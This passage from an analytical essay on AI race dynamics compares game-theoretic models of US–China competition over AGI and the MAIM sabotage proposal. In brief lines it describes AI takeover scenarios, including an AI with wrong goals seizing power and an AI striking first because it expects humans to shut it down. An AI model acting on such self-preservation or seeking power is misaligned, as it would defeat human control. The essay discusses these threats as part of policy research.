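Each side deploys as soon as deploying first is worth more than coming second. The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares them, leaving the condition that *V* is greater than *I*/π. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Waiting does not protect a side from its rival's mistakes, so the size of the possible disaster gives it no reason to wait.

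Tan compared this with a nuclear standoff. In that case π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used in reply, and a side that waits survives and gets 0. A first strike is then worthwhile only if *V* is greater than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

This threshold rises with the damage *D*. It also rises without limit as π approaches zero, which happens when the enemy has a secure second-strike capability. So fear of a terrible war deters a nuclear attack, but fear of a terrible accident doesn't affect the decision to deploy AGI.

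The difference is large even with modest figures. Suppose that *I* is 10, that π is 50 per cent, and that AGI is worth 60 to the winner. (Tan gave no numbers, so these are illustrative too.)

| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of *V* needed for a nuclear first strike | 120 | 1,020 |
| Value of *V* needed to deploy AGI first | 20 | 20 |
| Expected payoff from deploying AGI first | −30 | −480 |
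| Expected payoff from coming second | −50 | −500 |

In both columns, a side does better by 20 if it deploys first but still expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed AGI. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of *V* where this is true. It runs from 20 to 120 in the first column and from 20 to 1,020 in the second, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. A planner who cared equally about both sides would count the damage twice, and with *D* at 100 would not deploy until *V* reached 220.

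(The condition Tan prints for the region to exist contains an algebraic slip. Worked through correctly, and with *S* below one half, the region exists whenever *D* is greater than *SI* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)). If the loser gets nothing, any catastrophe with a cost above zero is enough.)

Tan concluded from the cancellation effect that a limited AI disaster would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making the winner share the prize. Otherwise, in the model, both sides would only raise their estimate of *D*, which does not affect the decision. This is bleak for the many people who hope that such a disaster would frighten governments into cooperating, as Chernobyl might have done for nuclear power.

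Things get worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Both can believe this, though at least one must be wrong. A side with this belief has an extra reason to deploy first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the chances of safety it assigns to the two AGIs. Suppose it gives its own AGI a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. With *D* at 100, the value of *V* at which it deploys falls from 20 to zero, so it would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it, just to stop its rival from deploying one it thought more dangerous. With this belief, a larger *D* speeds up the race. Tan attributed this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

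### If neither side deploys

The model's most important assumption is that when one side waits, its rival also waits in the nuclear case but deploys at once in the AGI case. Tan therefore gives the waiting side 0 in the first case and −(1 − π)*D* in the second. Most of the contrast between the two cases comes from this assumption, and only some of it from anything special about AI, since a nuclear power that expected to be attacked if it waited wouldn't get 0 either.

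If both sides hold back from AGI, neither causes a catastrophe and each gets 0, which is better than −30. Mutual restraint is better throughout the suicide region, because a side that deploys there expects a loss by definition. Two sides in the region are therefore playing an assurance game, and the size of the catastrophe does matter.

Suppose that if both sides rush to deploy, each has an even chance of being first and only the one that succeeds bears *I*. If *D* is 100, each then expects −40. A side that deploys by mistake loses 30, while one that waits by mistake loses only 10, so under Schelling's rule a side should hold back unless it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will deploy. If *D* is 1,000, the threshold rises to about 98 per cent. The catastrophe, which dropped out of Tan's comparison, now makes each side far more willing to wait when it suspects that its rival will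 deploy.

Tan answers that the race has already begun. He contrasts his model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published at RAND in 2025, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. He thinks their model describes the choice two sides face before a race starts, and that each side must now take the other's acceleration as given. His reply is coherent, but it assumes that each side is nearly certain the other will accelerate, which a model of fear ought to explain. It is also a factual claim about China, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

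If both sides waited, the chance of a safe AGI would also improve. Tan assumes that this chance grows with the time *t* spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the speed of learning. If research so far has brought π to 50 per cent, spending the same amount of time again would raise it to 75 per cent. With *V* at 60 and *D* at 100, deploying first would then be worth 10 instead of −30. Both sides would have to wait for this to happen, because a side that waits alone is still exposed to whatever its rival deploys.

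Ash had claimed that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* includes a model that tests this claim. In this model, the winner gains as much as the loser loses, each side has an even chance of winning if both race, and the winner may lose control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only while a side that builds alone can expect to come out ahead. If the disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a side can no longer expect to gain by building alone once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent, and the race becomes an assurance game. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is correct only if a catastrophe would be no worse than victory would be good.

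An assurance game can still end in a race. Just past the crossover, where the chance of disaster is 11 per cent, a side following Schelling's rule races if it sees more than about a 10 per cent chance that its rival will. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, that threshold rises to about 56 per cent. The case for racing is therefore most persuasive to a government that thinks it will probably keep control of its AI and fears what a rival would do with the same technology.

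### What the loser keeps

Tan also assumes that the side in second place keeps almost nothing. The model requires only that the prize be split very unequally. With the figures above and *D* at 100, giving the loser 20 per cent of the prize raises the value at which a side deploys from 20 to only about 33, and giving it 40 per cent raises that value to 100. The suicide region disappears when the loser's share reaches about 45 per cent.

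Aschenbrenner gave the fullest argument for expecting such an unequal result. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition defeated Iraq's army, then the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner estimated the American lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might have the same effect. If AI systems improved themselves very quickly, a few months might be enough. He thought such a lead would even let a country disable a rival's nuclear weapons, which many strategists doubt.

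The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition had already built and deployed its better tanks and aircraft. A country that leads in AI would still have to turn its lead into hardware. Bauschard asked how a small advantage in the best model could become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances should stop mattering. Aschenbrenner's answer was that superintelligence would also automate the factories, so the leader could produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. But the leader would still have to build the first of those factories, which would give the rival some time to react.

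Even those who favour racing disagree about how large the winner's advantage would be. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares their terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 as one sufficient for "complete world domination". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority". *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that he has also spoken of an "eternal 1991", meaning a permanent version of the American position after the Soviet Union fell. Russia lost an empire in 1991, but it kept its government and its nuclear arsenal. If coming second would mean this, *L* is large but far from infinite, and each side can tolerate much more suspicion than the comparison with the Aztecs suggests.

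### Breakout

If both sides would prefer mutual restraint, the natural remedy is a treaty. Aschenbrenner called this hope "fanciful". Neither government will accept serious limits until it believes that AGI is close and dangerous, but by then it will also believe that AGI will determine which side dominates. He thought the temptation to cheat would be greatest when a treaty became politically possible. He added that governments had done poorly with climate treaties, which he considered much easier.

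Aschenbrenner based his case on the difference between reducing an arsenal and abolishing it. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts, but each kept thousands of nuclear weapons. If one had secretly built another hundred, the other could still have destroyed it, whereas if both had disarmed completely, those hundred weapons would have put the honest side at the cheat's mercy. An agreement can survive cheating only if "breakout", a sudden dash to get ahead, would gain the cheat little. Aschenbrenner thought that disarmament during rapid technological change was just as fragile as disarmament to zero, giving the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example.

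An agreement to hold back from superintelligence would have both weaknesses. Neither side would have superintelligent systems to protect it if the other cheated, and the technology would be changing quickly. If a lead of a few months were decisive, a side that discovered cheating after six months would be too late to respond. Both sides would know this, so even a government that intended to comply would have reason to prepare to build superintelligence quickly itself.

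The strength of this argument depends on whether a side could break out quickly and without being seen. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to need about 100 gigawatts of power, which would be very hard to hide. But a side that stole a finished system would not need to repeat the training, and Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal one from a poorly guarded American laboratory and use it to begin its own rapid cycle of improvement. Tan expects perfect monitoring to calm the race early on, because a side that knows its rival is years away has time to be careful. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect if a side that sees it is about to lose deploys an unsafe system in self-defence.

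Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States and its allies must win, and by a comfortable margin. With a lead of only two months, they would rush through the most dangerous stage for fear of China, but with two years they could stop for six months to make sure their systems were safe. Once it was clear that they would win, they could offer China a deal. They would promise not to interfere in its affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own programme. His model was the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries that gave up the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power.

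The plan avoids the problem of having to trust a rival to keep an agreement between equals, but it requires a lead that the United States may not have. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of an article in *Foreign Policy*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the American ones. By Aschenbrenner's standard, a lead that short leaves little or no room for caution.

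The plan also requires China to wait for the offer. Aschenbrenner expected that, for a limited period, the leader would not yet have turned its superintelligence into missile defences or swarms of drones, and everyone else would have "a big incentive" to disable its computing clusters. He hoped that an early deal would prevent a last-ditch attack. A Chinese government that accepted his account of what losing means would have its strongest reason to attack while the American lead was obvious but not yet decisive.

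## The view that racing invites attack and restraint pays

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, argued against racing, starting from this danger of attack. They accepted for the sake of argument what people like Aschenbrenner believe about superintelligence and asked what else would follow.

They described the case for racing as depending on two beliefs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. This would require its capabilities to arrive in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and to be enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments are rational, want survival above everything else and understand what superintelligence would mean, since a government that did not understand this would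 have no reason to race.

If both beliefs are true, an American project to build superintelligence threatens the survival of China and Russia, and both countries know it. They have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds, because they could not stop it afterwards. They could disable American data centres and chip factories with a cyberattack, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons, and might hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman thought the non-nuclear options made an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response. They also cited a war game in which players who had fallen behind in such a race regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because people who play war games do not put their own cities at risk.

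Spying makes the problem worse for the United States as the leader. If China can steal the research, it can keep pace with little effort, and the United States gains little by racing. If China can't steal it, it has more reason to attack. Strict security would also mean moving the work to a few heavily guarded sites, so an attacker would have fewer targets to hit.

### Three exceptions, and a fourth

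Katzke and Futerman acknowledged three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. The first is that its rivals have not realized what superintelligence would mean. But in that case they are not racing, so the United States does not need to race either.

The second is that the United States develops superintelligence in secret. Katzke and Futerman thought this unlikely to work, because a rival could watch for new data centres, heavy electricity use, chip orders and researchers' movements. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union.

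The third is that China thinks it is likely enough to win the race that an attack isn't worth the risk. This requires a very close race, in which both sides put nearly everything they have into speed. That rules out Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a long lead on safety, because a lead long enough for that would also be long enough to frighten China into attacking.

A fourth possibility is that a rival understands the danger, sees it coming and expects to lose, but still does not dare to attack. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, found it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They also thought policymakers would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slower to attack but also slower to guard against losing control of it. Still, they noted that the United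 States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and thought a state might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

Katzke and Futerman's argument requires the leap to be sudden enough to be decisive, yet visible early enough for the rival to attack. They relied on the size of the data centres to give that warning. But large data centres also serve ordinary customers, so a rival might not know which ones to fear until the leap had begun.

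### What the winner would win

A country that avoided or survived a war would still have to keep control of its superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how hard this would be, but they argued that the risk of losing control is greater if the belief in a decisive advantage is correct. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. The belief also requires a sudden leap in capability, which would leave very little time to find new methods of control when the old ones failed. Racing adds to the risk by drawing people and money away from safety research.

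Rendall and colleagues pointed out that Schelling's problem could reappear between people and machines. People might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI expected them to shut it down. Each would then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

The last danger is to the winner's own political system. Winning could threaten the democracy that Americans who favour racing usually say they want to protect from a Chinese victory. Whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have as large an advantage over other Americans as the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman thought a coup would become far easier. Even without one, democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people, who would have developed the system quickly, in secret and without public consent.

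A racing country faces these dangers one after another, so its chances of avoiding each one multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that it has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a ruinous war, then an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, and then an 80 per cent chance of remaining a democracy. Even if it is certain to finish first, its chance of getting what it raced for is only about 51 per cent. In Schelling's terms, the dangers reduce the value of striking alone and make racing by mistake more harmful.

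Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race is a "trust dilemma", their term for an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This reading assumes that their table lists the second player's payoff first in each cell. In the usual order, restraint would be better whatever the rival did.) A state loses 8 if it races when its rival holds back, and 1 if it holds back when its rival races. Under Schelling's general rule, it should therefore hold back unless it is more than about 89 per cent sure that its rival will race. The threshold is this high almost entirely because the example gives mutual restraint a payoff of 10, five times the payoff for racing alone.

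Another of their examples shows how a state might still race. The United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling its own superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States does not. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as losing control of its own, holding back carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster and racing only 10 per cent, so the United States races. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building one below 10 per cent. But the example leaves out the risk of war, which is central to Katzke and Futerman's case. If racing also carried more than about an 11 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, holding back would be safer again.

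### Three models of the race

Whether the race is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, and several people have tried to settle the question with formal models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), describes a race that can be either game. In its model, two equal countries each choose between developing AGI at an ordinary pace and speeding up at the expense of safety. Exactly one country gets there first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If either country speeds up, both also lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse, war and loss of control. If only one speeds up, the slower country still has a chance *x* of being first, where *x* is less than one half.

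The table gives the payoffs, with invented figures in which *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3.

| What the two countries do | Expected payoff to this country | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the ordinary pace | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country speeds up | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 46 |
| Both speed up | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 30 |
| Only the other speeds up | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 14 |

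With *c* at 10, each country does better by speeding up whatever the other does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* at 30, a country prefers the ordinary pace as long as the other keeps to it. In general, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*

The left side, 16 in the example, is what a country gains by speeding up alone, before subtracting its loss from the danger. The result therefore depends on how the shared danger compares with the advantage of a head start.

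If the other country speeds up, both face the danger *c* whatever this one does, so the danger does not affect which choice is better for it, just as in Tan's model. This is why a mutual race is always an equilibrium too. By Schelling's rule, a country can tolerate a chance of up to 1 − (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c* that its rival will speed up. With *c* at 30, that is about 47 per cent. To tolerate 90 per cent, a country would have to think the danger ten times as large as the gain from a head start.

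Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in every round until AGI arrives, earning some return on their investment each time. Restraint can then survive even when *c* is 10, provided that careful development earns a higher return in the rounds before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to return only about 0.7 more per round than speeding up unilaterally. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to return 6 more. An agreement that holds while AGI is distant may therefore fail as AGI approaches. A threat to speed up permanently if the other side cheats can also support restraint, but only if each side can detect cheating.

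Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when a state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. A state in their model gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* runs from 0 (winning brings no special advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control, each state gets −*C*. A state that pauses and still wins runs no risk of this, while a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of it, a figure they based on surveys of AI researchers. If *s* is a state's own level of safety (1 for pausing, 0.85 for racing) and *r* is its rival's, its expected payoff is

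(chance of winning) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (chance of losing) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

Racing improves a state's chance of winning, and it does so more when there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes. This uncertainty is σ. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too as long as

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)] × (1 − *P*) − 1

where *s* is now 0.85 and *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For two equal states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, racing alone raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent, and the threshold for *C* is about 1.6. A mutual pause is therefore an equilibrium if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. By the same method, a state should pause even against a rival that races once *C* passes about 8.9. Between the two figures the race is an assurance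 game.

Roussel and colleagues treated *C* as the deciding variable, though the others shift the thresholds. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning. Inequality between the states can be a bigger problem. If the leader would win 95 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, it does better to pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent by racing, and it will do so unless *C* is above about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues called this case "subversion".

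In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, restraint means that neither side builds superintelligence, and each side then gets 0. Let *g* be the value of winning, *d* the cost of a disaster to each side, and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. A side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*g* − *qd*, so restraint is an equilibrium if

*q* > *g* / (*g* + *d*)

This generalises the 10 per cent threshold, which applied to a disaster nine times as bad as victory is good. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing to the other side would be, so Ash's fear of losing can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But how bad losing would be does affect how much suspicion a side can tolerate before racing. With *q* at 20 per cent and *d* at nine times *g*, the limit falls from 56 per cent if losing is as bad as winning is good to 20 per cent if losing is as bad as the disaster.

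| Model | What restraint means | Restraint is an equilibrium if | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Both develop AGI at the ordinary pace | (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c* | The shared danger compared with the gain from a head start |
| Roussel and colleagues | Both pause for safety, but one still wins | *C* is above about 1.6 (equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | The cost of losing control |
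| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Neither builds superintelligence | *q* > *g* / (*g* + *d*) | The chance of losing control and how bad that would be |

The three models disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. In all of them, a race between equals is a prisoner's dilemma if the danger is small compared with the prize, and an assurance game if the danger is larger. The models can't show which game the United States and China are playing, because nobody has measured the payoffs.

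The difference in what counts as restraint is more serious. In the first two models, one side still wins after both show restraint, and its advantage may be decisive. Two governments that followed such an agreement would each have an even chance of ending up at the other's mercy, so the reason to attack would remain. Only an agreement that neither side will build superintelligence addresses the fear that Katzke and Futerman began with, and it also requires the most of both sides.

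### Whether racing makes the danger worse

All these models rest on the assumption that haste is dangerous. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, offered some evidence for this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage granted that safety teams' greater experience might partly explain the shorter testing. If so, companies should also have fixed more of the known faults before release, but OpenAI had recently had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o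 that flattered its users.

This evidence is about companies that compete for customers, and governments might behave differently. But it casts doubt on the hope that careful development will bring greater benefits along the way. In the repeated version of the RAND model, restraint can last despite a small danger only if careful development has that advantage.

Brundage also thought that rapid progress could lead to war. He called this preemptive war, although he described a preventive attack to keep a rival from getting more powerful AI. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and get used to talking to each other. Brundage feared that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, and that a government might think it had no time to check what it had heard. He also described a "flash war", in which automated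 systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene.

Sarah Kreps drew nearly the opposite conclusion in the same volume. She thought the greatest danger was a long period when nobody knows what anyone else has, and that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would end that period sooner. If she is right, slowing down carries a risk that Katzke and Futerman did not account for. But her argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, and Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy.

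Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put the case against racing in its most general form. To them, a country is racing if the main purpose of what it does about advanced AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. They showed what its advocates believe with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. They then listed five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

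- an AI with the wrong goals takes power
- a person or group uses an obedient AI to dominate everyone else
- a state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- a series of smaller shocks leads to the collapse of society
- people hand over power to AI little by little, until they no longer control it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that racing makes such catastrophes more likely. The five depend on different assumptions, so someone who finds one far-fetched has little reason to dismiss the others. This makes their case stronger than one that depends only on war or only on losing control. They also granted that racing has benefits. If AGI can cure diseases, it is better to have it early, and safety researchers may need more powerful systems to study.

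Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's most important disagreement with Tan is about whether a government should take its rival's behaviour as given. They accepted that racing might be justified against a rival that was certain to race, but they thought such certainty implausible and pointed out that a government can influence what its rival does. Racing makes the rival more likely to race, so a government that races because it expects a race may cause one. Offers of cooperation, perhaps combined with some form of deterrence, make the rival less likely to race.

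Rendall and colleagues applied this to China in October 2026. They saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States was even letting Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which it would hardly do in an all-out race. They accepted the AI policy scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence came almost entirely from Americans, many of them in the technology industry. But they warned that China might start racing if it came to believe the story. This evidence covers what China says and does in public, so it would not reveal a secret programme.

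They also suggested that governments share what they learn about keeping a superintelligence under control. A government can do this without trusting anyone, and has reason to, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing such information makes the rival's programme safer and signals that the country sharing it would rather not race. But it would not reassure a country that expects its rival to use a perfectly controlled superintelligence against it.

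### If one side is not afraid

The case for restraint can fail if only one side doubts the danger. In the RAND example, if one government puts the shared harm from haste at 30 and the other puts it at 10, the second will speed up whatever the first does. The first would prefer mutual restraint, but if it knows what the second believes, it expects a payoff of 30 from speeding up and only 14 from keeping to the ordinary pace. It therefore speeds up too, although it thinks this is dangerous. Abraham and colleagues assumed that both countries see the same risks, and listed differing perceptions among the limits of their model.

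A government may also care more about dominance than about shared safety, although Katzke and Futerman assumed that states want above all to survive. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way would consider defeat as bad as extinction. The comparison that makes restraint attractive would therefore have little influence on them, and they might accept a greater than 10 per cent chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

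Confidence, like ambition, can make a side prefer to race. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, suppose one side has an 80 per cent chance of winning and thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good. It prefers a race to mutual restraint if it puts the chance of disaster below about 6 per cent.

It matters which claim the doubting side doubts. A government that does not believe in superintelligence has no reason to race towards it. A government that believes superintelligence would be decisive, and is sure it could control it, is a harder case. Katzke and Futerman argue that these two beliefs are hard to reconcile, because the sudden leap that would make superintelligence decisive would also make it hard to control. This is a good argument, but it will help only if that government accepts it.

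Roussel and colleagues thought opinion was moving in the right direction, though they admitted that there still seemed to be little room for a pause. They cited warnings from leading researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the network of AI safety institutes that followed in 2024. But signing a declaration commits a government to little, and Rendall and colleagues found that the Trump administration had announced a policy of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about control. Company leaders seem more worried. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, yet both continue to build more powerful systems. They may do so because they value winning very highly or because they expect others to build such systems anyway, and their behaviour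 does not show which.

Two governments that both feared superintelligence might still distrust each other. Katzke and Futerman thought they could trust an agreement if each showed the other that it was reliably rational, and that inspections would mainly help get the agreement started. This resembles Schelling's finding that fear does not compound between rational players who know each other's motives. But Baliga and Sjöström showed how a small private doubt about those motives can spread until nearly everyone arms. That doubt would be hard to remove here, because a government that secretly wanted dominance would also claim to want only safety.

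The prospect of an attack on its data centres might restrain a government that ignores the other two dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, which are losing control of the AI and damaging democracy. A government that trusts its engineers will not be restrained by the first, nor a dictatorship by the second. Attack is also the only one of the three dangers that a rival can increase on purpose.

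## The view that threats of sabotage can keep the balance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They called this balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which no nuclear power attacks another because it would not survive the retaliation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

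Proponents of this view thought the balance was already forming, whatever anyone's official policy was. A government that watches a rival approach superintelligence fears that the rival may lose control of the system, or may keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Either outcome would threaten the government's survival, so it has reason to stop the project without first working out which is more likely.

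States also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. Most laboratories guard their information poorly, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already the job of spy agencies and cyber commands, so they would hardly need special orders.

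The options range from covert interference with a project, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts with the mildest option gives its rival a chance to back down and shows that it is prepared to go further.

A balance that forms by itself may be dangerous, so much of the proposal is about making it more stable. States should tell each other how their attacks would escalate and which projects would provoke them. They should not fortify their data centres so heavily that rivals can no longer attack them, because this would look like preparing to seek dominance. They should also let each other inspect AI projects, so that verification can gradually replace spying and sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs do AI research without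 human help and design their own successors. They think this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

### What takes the place of retaliation

MAD threatens retaliation for an attack, but under MAIM the state that carries out the threat strikes first, at an unfinished project that has harmed nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call MAIM's sabotage preemptive, but most of it would be preventive, because the danger is what the rival could do after its project succeeded.

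Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which he considers a fundamental mistake. In his view, the nuclear peace held because neither side could launch a first strike without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both sides to remain able to carry one out.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven things that make MAD effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons survive, and enough of those get through. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides know all of this. Wildeford and Delaney thought MAIM clearly lacked four of the seven, because nobody knows which advance in AI would justify a response, a rival might not see the advance, attacks that use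 AI could be hard to trace, and governments do not yet think in these terms. They called the other three doubtful.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this is the wrong test, because the prospect of sabotage makes a project less likely to succeed whether or not anyone can retaliate or the victim knows who did it. That is true of the damage sabotage does, but they also want early, mild attacks to serve as a warning to the rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that takes the sabotage for an accident, or blames a third country, will not get that warning.

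MAIM has something like a second-strike capability, because an attack on data centres doesn't disable the victim's missiles or hackers. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the idea conceded that MAIM is less stable than MAD but saw no reason why sabotaging a rival's project would stop the rival from sabotaging one's own. If fear of sabotage were the only problem, neither side would gain much by going first, since the other could still retaliate.

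This protection may not last. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the proposal about a week after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of their objections, as Mazarr later restated it, was that a side that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then block the attack. Until then, its data centres are as exposed as Schelling's 2,000 bombers, so a government that expects sabotage has a reason to reach superintelligence quickly.

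### Whether a state would carry out the threat

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat was credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about the size and fragility of the most advanced projects partly answers this, because the attacker might need to hit only a few of them, though it would still have to be willing to do so.

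Something like Schelling's rule shows when it would be. Suppose that sabotage costs a state *k* in expected retaliation, that it stops a real bid for dominance with probability *m*, and that a successful bid would do the state harm of *H*. (The letters and all the figures are illustrative and come from none of these writers.) The state gains by attacking only if it thinks the chance that its rival is making such a bid is above

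*k* / (*mH*)

If *k* is 5, *m* is one half and *H* is 50, the threshold is 20 per cent. If *k* rises to 30, because the victim might reply with nuclear weapons, the threshold is above 100 per cent, so no amount of evidence would justify an attack and the threat is empty. If *k* stays at 5 but *H* is 1,000, the threshold falls to 1 per cent and almost any suspicion would justify an attack.

Critics of MAIM say both that the threat is not credible and that it puts both sides on a hair trigger. These complaints apply at opposite extremes of *H*, so they can't both be true of one government at the same time. But *H* depends on what a government believes, which can change. A government that dismisses superintelligence as science fiction this year may be terrified of it next year, and could move from one extreme to the other without spending long in between.

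Wildeford and Delaney thought retaliation might do enormous harm. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite such threats to argue that deterrence works without precise red lines, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But if these threats protect the power grid, they may also protect American data centres.

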